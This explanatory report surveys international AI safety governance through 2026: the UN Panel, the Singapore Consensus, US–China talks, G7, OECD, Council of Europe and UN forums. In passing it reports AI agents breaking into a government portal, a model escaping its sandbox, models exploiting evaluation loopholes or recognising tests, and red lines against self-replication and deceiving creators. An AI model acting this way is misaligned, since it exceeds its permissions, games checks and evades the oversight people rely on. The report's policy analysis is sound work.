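The UN Panel's figures run to May 2026. The Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues until May 2027, when governments meet in New York for the next UN dialogue on AI, the systems will be able to complete such tasks about three to eight times as long as in May 2026.

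A report can even miss events that happen before it is published. The Panel published its findings 12 days after an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Its members wrote that evidence of agents violating their instructions was accumulating, but they could not have included this case because the Australian government did not disclose it until September.

Updates between editions are the obvious remedy, and the two that Bengio's team issued in 2025 show that a small group can produce them. The UN Panel plans thematic briefs, but the subjects it has named include the environment, child safety, governance tools, space and financial markets, none of which is mainly about frontier risk. The list is open, so the members could add a brief on agents or biological misuse. This would be wise because a year's delay matters most in those areas.

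Some findings also last longer than others. A test score can be out of date within weeks, while the neglect of small languages or the concentration of computing power changes slowly. Warnings about methods can stay relevant too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models increasingly exploited loopholes in evaluations, and Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox that summer was an example. An institute that had read the warning already had reason to check whether its own test environments were secure.

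## Choosing research that rival countries can share

Scientific assessments can only draw on existing studies, and there are still too few good studies on loss of control and biological weapons. Countries could fill these gaps faster by dividing the work. But the United States and China build most frontier models and compete over them, so each government has to ask whether a joint project would also help its rival.

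Rival countries have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use cases like this to work out which AI safety research governments could share today.

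American and Chinese scientists already cooperate on AI safety. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Four tests for a joint project

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks, which amount to four questions about a proposed project:

- Would it make the most advanced AI more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous? Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful.
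- Would it help a rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it reveal sensitive information about something other than AI? Scientists who estimate the threat AI poses to a country's power grid may need to know the grid's weak points.
- Would it give a partner an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software?

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification methods and shared protocols are easier subjects for cooperation than shared infrastructure or evaluations, but it doesn't advise against cooperating on the latter two.

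The judgements are qualitative, without scores or weights. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and two work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in finding topics they can discuss. A Chinese official might add a fifth question, such as whether a method for tracking chips would mainly help the United States enforce its export controls.

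### Verification, standards and biological tests

The table applies the four questions to three kinds of research. Bucknall and colleagues mention biological testing only briefly, so the last column extends their reasoning about evaluations in general.

| Question | Verification methods | Evaluation standards | Tests for biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it advance dangerous capabilities? | Rarely | No, if it records existing practice | Sometimes, by showing a weapons developer how much progress a model has made |
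| Does it favour one side? | Little, if both already know the facts they are checking | It can, if a state promotes rules that suit its own companies | Yes, if one side has better elicitation techniques |
| Does it reveal sensitive information? | The research may reveal hardware details, and inspections could reveal more | Little, if the standards stay general | Often, because good tasks draw on knowledge of weapons and defences |
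| Does it open a way to do harm? | A partner could plant a flaw that lets it cheat later | Hardly at all | A partner could misuse the tasks or its access to the model |

Verification is relatively easy to share because it checks an existing claim. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, the verifier only has to confirm or refute that statement, which is less intrusive than finding out what data the developer used. The Open Skies Treaty limited surveillance flights in a similar way, letting members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

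Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws in verification tools by developing them in public and paying people who find weaknesses. Using the tools is harder than designing them, because an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how the owner protects the site. Many of the methods are at an early stage, so rivals could agree to do this research together and still be years away from a system that either would trust.

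Evaluation standards reveal even less sensitive information. For example, a rule that evaluators must report how many attempts a model got contains no secrets. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have long used standard-setting to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese actors have misused the process only in exceptional cases.

A standard for reporting elicitation is much safer to share than the techniques themselves. Telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A rival that learned an evaluator's best technique could likewise build it into its own products.

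Tests for biological risk do worst on all four questions, but some related work is suitable for sharing. The latest edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. It also calls for thresholds for unacceptable risk, filters that remove weapons-related material from training data, and worldwide screening of commercial DNA orders.

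Countries could agree on the design of an uplift study, including the number of novices, the comparison group and the scoring, while each used its own secret tasks. They also share an interest in DNA screening, because a buyer turned away by a supplier in one country can try a supplier in another. But they should keep secret the known ways of evading the screening. Deciding what to share component by component therefore makes more sense than putting all of biology off limits.

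The four tests measure how risky it is to share a piece of work, but are little help in judging how much anyone would gain. A joint study of biased chatbot answers would pass easily, but governments have far more need for evidence on whether models can help make a pathogen, and a joint study of that would mostly fail. Officials who looked only for safe topics could end up cooperating on work that hardly matters.

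### How scientists drew up the Singapore Consensus

Singapore belongs to the Network and is on good terms with China, which makes it a convenient host. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to discuss a draft list of research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how the topics were chosen.

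An eight-member committee wrote the draft, with members from Berkeley, MIT, Mila, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They started from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British institute. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text several times to capture points of broad agreement. They mention no vote or ranking in their account, and readers can't tell which topics they dropped.

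The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Others came from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes, the EU AI Office, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Lab. No one from the American institute is on the contributor list.

Song and colleagues limited the agenda to technical research that makes general-purpose AI more trustworthy, and excluded policy research. They sorted it into three areas:

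- Risk assessment covers tests, forecasts, more precise measurement and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model.
- Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result.
- Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it goes wrong.

They also identify some "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain from sharing, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. They cite Bucknall and colleagues for this idea but are slightly more hopeful, counting certain risk evaluations among the promising areas.

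### What changed in 2026

The second meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and the new edition came out in July. The steering committee grew from eight members to fourteen, and the number from Chinese organisations rose from two to five. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also joined.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse. It had been a subsection of control in 2025, but they made it a separate area because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also gave more attention to models that recognise when someone is testing them, and to open-weight models, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

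A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles. For example, developers should give an agent only the permissions it needs, make its actions traceable and ensure that people can interrupt it. These are practical rules more than research questions, so the agenda now also includes steps companies could take today.

The 2026 text also makes a stronger claim about danger, stating that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". The International AI Safety Report was more cautious five months earlier, although both rely partly on developers' inability to rule out serious misuse.

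### What an agenda can commit anyone to

The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI scientist's participation does not oblige OpenAI to fund or share anything. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call their text a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and it assigns no tasks and sets no budget.

An agenda can still influence decisions. A funder can base a call for proposals on it, and a researcher at Tsinghua can use it to show that colleagues abroad consider her topic important. Common definitions also help. Both editions use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its specification, while Bucknall and colleagues use it for checking almost any claim about AI, including whether a country is complying with an agreement. Negotiators who did not notice the difference could agree to "verification research" and expect quite different projects.

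Companies won't necessarily use better research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability. The next edition would be more useful if it also reported which priorities had received money, from whom, and with what results, so that readers could tell whether the agenda had changed what scientists study.

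### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have also met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These are track-two talks, in which people without official authority discuss subjects that governments find harder to raise. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have led them.

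| Meeting | Main request |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross five red lines: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving its creators |
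| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare jointly for emergencies, developers should demonstrate that their systems are safe, and funders should pay for independent research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before release, and countries should agree on red lines that they can verify |

The clearest effect is on other scientists. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting when they choose verification as a subject for cooperation, and both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite their paper. The same people also carry ideas between forums. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang all sat on the Singapore steering committee in 2026.

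Any effect on governments is harder to establish. In November 2024, two months after the Venice meeting, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But officials from the two countries had their own reasons to agree and had already held talks on AI in Geneva that May. The dialogues may have made such subjects easier to raise, but the public record can't show whether they did. No leading developer is known to have adopted the one-third spending target.

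### China's institutions and proposals

China is outside the Network but has two members on the UN Panel. It has no dominant government institute like Britain's. In February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing bodies that includes Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Foreign institutes can contact the association, but they would probably have to work with one of its members to run a joint test. The academy published voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed.

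Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and states founded it a year later. China presents it as a way to spread AI's benefits to developing countries as well as to coordinate rules, so safety is only part of its purpose.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is the fullest recent statement of proposals by Chinese authors. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh again led the programme. Contributors included Huawei, Baidu, MiniMax, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI. The contributors say the text does not represent any country's position.

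They call for "coordinated governance", in which countries, companies and others divide responsibilities clearly and share evidence about risks. It would have five parts:

- Coordinate safety evaluations so that others can compare, interpret and review the results.
- Coordinate verification so that others can check safety commitments and track them over time.
- Report incidents and respond to them jointly, so that one platform's or country's experience protects others.
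- Coordinate the governance of agents and open models, with responses that depend on severity and responsibility that others can trace.
- Help more countries obtain and use evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies.

They also assessed how well prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most had institutions but were weaker on technical testing and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The countries were chosen for the study, so this figure doesn't describe the world as a whole.

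Western advocates of AI safety could accept most of this list. They differ more from the World Internet Conference on which dangers to deal with first. The Conference gives priority to crime, false information and failures of critical systems, which already cause harm. It wants dangerous capabilities tested before deployment, but considers the conditions for a catastrophe poorly understood.

The conference's contributors also begin with evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder subjects to share. The difficulty is understandable, since the country with the best testers has the most to lose from comparable test results, which would most benefit a country outside the Network.

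### The US–China dialogue

In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). InfoCom reports that the White House text gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

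The two governments described the dialogue somewhat differently. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, while China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent mentioned narrower topics, such as agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

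The channel's main purpose would be to prevent misunderstandings. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggests that existing safety institutes could employ the technical staff. The Medicare breach shows why domestic reporting has to come first, since a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received.

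Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange would be close to the Network's work on evaluation standards and would probably do well on the four tests if officials discussed procedures but not attack techniques.

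The summit produced few public details. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump said AI needed caution but rejected "globalist" regulation of it. These positions are compatible with a hotline and an exchange of testing methods, but hardly with a joint inspectorate. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* and HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* report that the two leaders met for an hour, three days after Washington announced new chip restrictions, and were due to meet again in Miami in December.

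BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish basic safety rules. That claim appears to rest on a single report. It was also unclear in the days after the summit whether officials had held the promised November round.

### Who pays for joint research

International funding for safety research is small, and the best-known programmes connect governments that already trust one another. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million and partners including its Canadian counterpart, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the total had reached about £27 million, with 60 projects in eight countries. This is still a small fraction of what a developer spends training one leading model.

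Governments also pledged money for research on AI-generated content when the Network began in November 2024. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years. The United States announced $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year. Research that depends on annual political decisions can lose its funding before it produces results.

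Pooling money does not guarantee efficiency either. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion project that includes the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule.

For research between rivals, parallel funding would be simpler than a common fund. Each government would pay its own scientists to study the same question, and the teams would exchange methods and results. No money would cross a border, neither side would have to open its computers to the other, and either could stop without leaving the other's researchers unfunded. Both governments would pay for some of the same work, but some duplication is useful when neither trusts the other's findings.

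### Including China or keeping a smaller circle

One reason to include China is that many countries use Chinese open-weight models. Western institutes can test those models after release, but they have little influence on how Chinese companies build them or when they publish them. Both sides also need to help design verification tools, because neither government would rely on a tool designed only by its rival.

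The security case for a smaller group is strongest for unreleased models and attack techniques. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In such a race, even a small hint about elicitation could be valuable. China's National Intelligence Law also requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese scientist may be unable to keep a promise of confidentiality if officials request the information. American companies also face government demands, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

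A smaller circle would also reassure the developers on whose goodwill the institutes depend.

These arguments are good reasons to share biological tasks, the best elicitation methods and test results for unreleased models only with close allies, but much weaker reasons to exclude Chinese scientists from work on incident definitions, reporting standards or verification. If the Network opened those discussions to Chinese institutions without making China a full member, it would give up little information and might gain standards that Chinese developers would use.

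A Network institute and a Chinese one could run an inexpensive trial by separately testing the same open-weight model on a harmless public benchmark. Both would follow the Network's published guidance and then exchange logs, and neither would need access to the other's computers. The trial would also show whether two teams can get the same score from written instructions alone, which the Network never tested in its own exercises. Singapore could host the comparison, since it has led joint tests and already brings scientists from both sides together.

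## How the G7, OECD, Council of Europe and United Nations fit in

The institutes in the Network can compare test scores, but governments mostly decide what to do about AI risks in other forums, including the Group of Seven (G7), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the United Nations. None of these four tests models, but they gather material that the Network lacks, such as companies' accounts of their own safety practices, news of incidents and assessments of harm to people's rights.

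### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and the country that chairs it sets the agenda for a year. In 2023, when Japan chaired the group, the members started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include managing risks before and after release, reporting a system's limitations publicly and sharing information about incidents.

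The G7 then asked the OECD to find out whether organisations were following the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a set of structured questions about practices and policies that organisations have been able to answer since February 2025. A company might explain who tests its models for weaknesses or how its staff report an incident, but it doesn't have to supply test results or a list of incidents.

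Nineteen organisations were in the first batch of reports, according to OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and 25 had reported by the end of 2025. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version, which also covers AI agents and separates model developers from companies that build applications or only use them. OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to report. By the end of November, the OECD had published 35 reports under the new version, bringing the total to 60. Those 35 included reports from only about 20 of the organisations that had promised one. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were still missing.

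The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but also RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea. It does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese organisation. The total can therefore keep rising without adding much to what is known about frontier AI.

Brookings, a US think tank, considers the framework a potentially important advance because companies could learn from one another's practices and business customers could compare AI products. Common questions make comparison easier, but the OECD publishes the answers without checking them, and organisations have to leave out anything confidential. Two developers can both report that outsiders tested their model, even if one gave the testers two days and the other two months.

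The same problem affects *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis of 20 early submissions. When presenting the analysis, the OECD (2025) said many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. This finding relies on organisations' own accounts of their practices, and companies with poor practices had little reason to volunteer.

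The Network could help with little extra work, because its guidance already lists what evaluators should record, such as how many attempts a model got and whether its safeguards were on. If the OECD asked developers for the same details, readers could tell a serious test from a superficial one. The Network would also regularly learn which methods companies use.

### Evian and the meetings around it

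France chaired the G7 in 2026. On 29 May the digital ministers promised talks with the OECD and members of the Network to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" (G7 (2026)). The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and concentrated on banks and hacking. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to study AI's opportunities and risks, and the G7's cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models.

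The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined G7 leaders for a working session, which the G7 Research Group describes as a first. Days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might let chosen countries or companies use such models for cyber defence, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Britain failed to get early access to Mythos 5.1 that September, so if the scheme had started by then, it did not guarantee early access for G7 members.

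The finance ministers followed up in October by agreeing to hold tabletop exercises, in which officials work through a simulated AI attack on the financial system. The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning* reports that the ministers may invite banks to take part. The scenario writers will need a realistic idea of what current models can do, which the institutes could provide.

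Progress towards a new institution was slower. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about creating an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). According to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), when the digital ministers met online on 20 October, France's statement as chair mentioned only the option of a dedicated high-level group. The group would coordinate four existing G7 channels, which belong to digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries.

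The ministers also agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, a report by Japan's Jiji Press. France suggested building on existing work by the Network, the OECD and standards bodies.

The October statement warned of unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, a danger the ministers had not mentioned in May. The break-ins by AI agents over the summer probably explain the change. But the October text is weak evidence that the US government now shares the concern, because it was a chair's statement, which does not need every member's agreement, whereas the May text was a joint declaration.

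Only G7 members and the OECD joined the October discussion of AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined a separate discussion at the same meeting, on protecting children online. Kenya and South Korea had helped design the Network's tests of AI agents, so they could have contributed to the security discussion too. The United States takes over the G7 chair in 2027, and the high-level group is unlikely to make much progress if the US government doesn't want it.

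### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich. It works through data, shared definitions and non-binding recommendations. In 2020, Canada and France led the creation of a separate body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), to support practical research on responsible AI. The OECD and GPAI merged their AI work in July 2024 and kept the GPAI name.

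At the merger, the partnership had 44 member countries, up from 28 countries and the EU in the old GPAI. It now included every OECD country. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, which are not OECD members, got an equal say in the joint programme. Every member of the Network except Kenya was therefore represented in the partnership, while China belonged to neither group.

The old GPAI relied on volunteer experts in working groups and on support centres in Montreal, Paris and later Tokyo. The OECD had permanent analysts, its own statistics and another network of experts, with groups on subjects such as incidents and risk. The merger brought these people into one programme, which should give the experts' work steadier support and a larger audience. But researchers may now have less freedom to pursue questions that governments have not put on the agenda.

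The programme the OECD lists includes data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership, and a study of agriculture. An official in a country with no AI institute could use much of this. But the merger did not create a laboratory, and the analysts have to divide their time between frontier risk and the rest of the programme.

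The OECD has done more on incidents than the other three bodies. Its AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, uses software to search news reports from around the world for incidents and hazards, and to group articles about the same event. This is cheap and covers countries that have no reporting law. But the monitor can find only what journalists have reported, so it could not have picked up the Medicare breach before Australia's prime minister announced it. Its totals may also rise simply because newspapers have become more interested in AI.

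In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for governments that want to collect incident reports directly. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. A country can base its own form on them without changing its legal definition of an incident. Services Australia would have learned much more from such a form than from an email to an inbox for security tips.

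But the framework does not require anyone to report, sets no deadline and provides no office to receive warnings. Its mandatory section is short, which makes it easier to adopt but less useful for investigations. To find out how an agent escaped, an institute needs the agent's logs and details of its permissions and network connections. The Network's members could draft an extra page of questions for such cases.

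### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on AI with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, and any country can ask to join.

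The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the 18th signatory in December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025). Three more parties signed in the first half of 2026, most recently Albania on 15 June, bringing the total to at least 21, counting the EU as one signatory. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

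The Council of Europe's AI treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch government's treaty register, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, includes Albania's signature but lists no date of entry into force for the EU, so the treaty was apparently not yet binding as of mid-2026. Because EU countries are joining through the EU, the three Council of Europe members will probably have to be countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Ukraine or Britain.

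Even then, the duties will vary. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has chosen the second option, according to the Dutch government. The treaty also exempts national defence. Governments will have to report to one another on what they have done, but the treaty provides no fines and no right to inspect a model.

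The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted a method for assessing such risks in November 2024. It is called HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment, and its use is voluntary. An assessment has four parts:

1. Assessors study the AI system and the setting in which people will use it, and decide whether it needs a closer look.
2. They consult people whom it may affect.
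3. They estimate how likely each harm is, how serious it would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it.
4. They plan how to prevent or reduce the harm and how people can seek redress.

They repeat the work when the system or its use changes.

A capability test gives a different kind of evidence. A welfare office might use a model to check 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. If the model catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 4,950 people, it judges about 95% of all claimants correctly. That would be a respectable benchmark score, but about 85% of the people it flags are honest.

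The harm this does depends on what the office does next. Most of it is easy to undo if a flag leads to a polite letter, but if the flag stops the payments at once, an honest family may lose its home before anyone hears the appeal. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A better test score would not have shown whether parents could challenge an accusation.

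HUDERIA has the opposite weakness, because consulting claimants won't reveal whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and assessors may have to take the developer's word for its error rates. Its results are also hard to compare across countries, because courts, appeals and welfare rules differ. A city planning a chatbot for Farsi speakers could start from the Network's joint tests of safeguards in Farsi. The city's completed assessment could then show the institutes which failures matter most to the people using a system, which they need to know when they test whole systems instead of models.

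### Geneva and the Security Council

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the UN Panel. El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, and more than 3,000 people attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue's membership, which includes China and dozens of countries that have no AI institute, is far larger than that of any other AI forum described here.

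The Dialogue receives the UN Panel's annual reports, Minkara writes. The Panel published its first report five days before the meeting, and the organisers scheduled one hour for its presentation on the opening morning, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A small delegation would have had trouble reading the report in time, let alone consulting its own scientists. The Dialogue can't test claims or commission studies, and governments don't have to respond to what they hear.

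The co-chairs identified four areas of growing agreement, which UN summarises:

- AI promises much for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Countries remain deeply unequal in computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and existing initiatives should fit together better.

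That summary omits evaluations and incident reports, though safety was one of the meeting's four themes. This partly reflects what most countries came to discuss. A government whose hospitals lack reliable electricity may reasonably care more about computing power than test protocols. The omission also means that delegates who wanted a decision about frontier risk did not get one.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when countries have fewer other ways to cooperate. The organisers could improve the second session, in May 2027, by releasing the Panel's report two months earlier and letting governments submit questions. The Network could answer the technical questions, and would learn which languages and uses its members had neglected.

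The Security Council has far more power because it can impose duties on every UN member, though five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can each veto its decisions. In 2004, its resolution 1540 ordered states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Strong evidence that AI helps such groups build biological weapons would raise the same concern.

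The Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed it. In November the signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (the Paris Call) listed the meeting among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation", according to the text on Government.nl, but they cited no decision from it.

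The UN's scientific arrangements don't suit the Security Council well, because it deals with war and peace and the UN Panel is not allowed to study military AI. Ambassadors who want to know what a model could do for an army have to ask national governments or AI companies, both of which may have an interest in the answer. The Network could explain how reliable a test is, but its members would hesitate to share sensitive results with a body that includes Russia and China.

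### Too many forums, or a useful reserve?

The main argument against having so many forums is that they take up specialists' time. If five forums each need two technical specialists for 20 working days a year, they take 200 working days in total, nearly a full year's work for one person. That is about 1% of the capacity of an institute with 100 specialists, but about 10% for an institute with ten. A small institute may have to choose between attending the meetings and running the tests discussed there.

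Some of the work also overlaps. The OECD already runs a public catalogue of tools and has contributed to another collection, the Trusted AI Commons, for India's AI summit. The signatories of the Paris Declaration now want a repository that could hold benchmarking tools too. If each collection uses its own format, researchers will spend time copying entries between them, and outdated versions of a test will stay in circulation.

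However, a government that blocks one forum can't always block the others. The United States voted against the UN Panel's members but took part in the G7's talks on frontier AI a few months later. China can't join the G7, but it can hear the UN Panel's findings in Geneva. With a single body, governments would have had to choose between American support and Chinese membership, and might have got neither.

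Having several forums offers less protection than their number suggests, because the same government could block them all. If three forums each had a 30% chance of being unable to act, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing together would be less than 3%. If they failed because the same government objected, it would be 30%. The United States belongs to the G7, the OECD and the Network and has a veto in the Security Council. It also controls exports from the leading American developers. A US refusal could therefore keep new evidence from all of these forums.

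Extra forums are most useful when they reach different governments or answer different questions. By that measure, the Geneva meeting and the Council of Europe's treaty add more than a fourth collection of evaluation tools would. It would be sensible for the forums to share technical work but keep their separate audiences. Institutes could write one account of a test and send it to the G7, the OECD and the UN, and governments could use the OECD's criteria whenever they exchange incident reports. Scientists would then have to prepare the evidence only once, even if officials still argued about policy in several places.

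| Body | Members | Evidence | Authority | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and the Hiroshima Process | Seven countries and the EU | Companies' accounts of their own practices | Political; the code is voluntary | Unverified answers; no Chinese members |
| OECD and GPAI | 44 countries at the 2024 merger | Incidents in the news, policy data, catalogue of tools | Shared definitions and non-binding recommendations | No model tests; misses incidents that nobody publicises |
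| Council of Europe | 46 member states; the AI treaty is open to others | Effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on countries that ratify, once in force | Apparently not in force by mid-2026; defence exempt; little on frontier capabilities |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; 163 countries attended in 2026 | The UN Panel's reports and governments' own experience | None beyond discussion | Little time for the science; no duty to respond |
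| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five with a veto | Briefings from governments, companies and experts | Can bind every UN member | Vetoes; no scientific panel on military AI |
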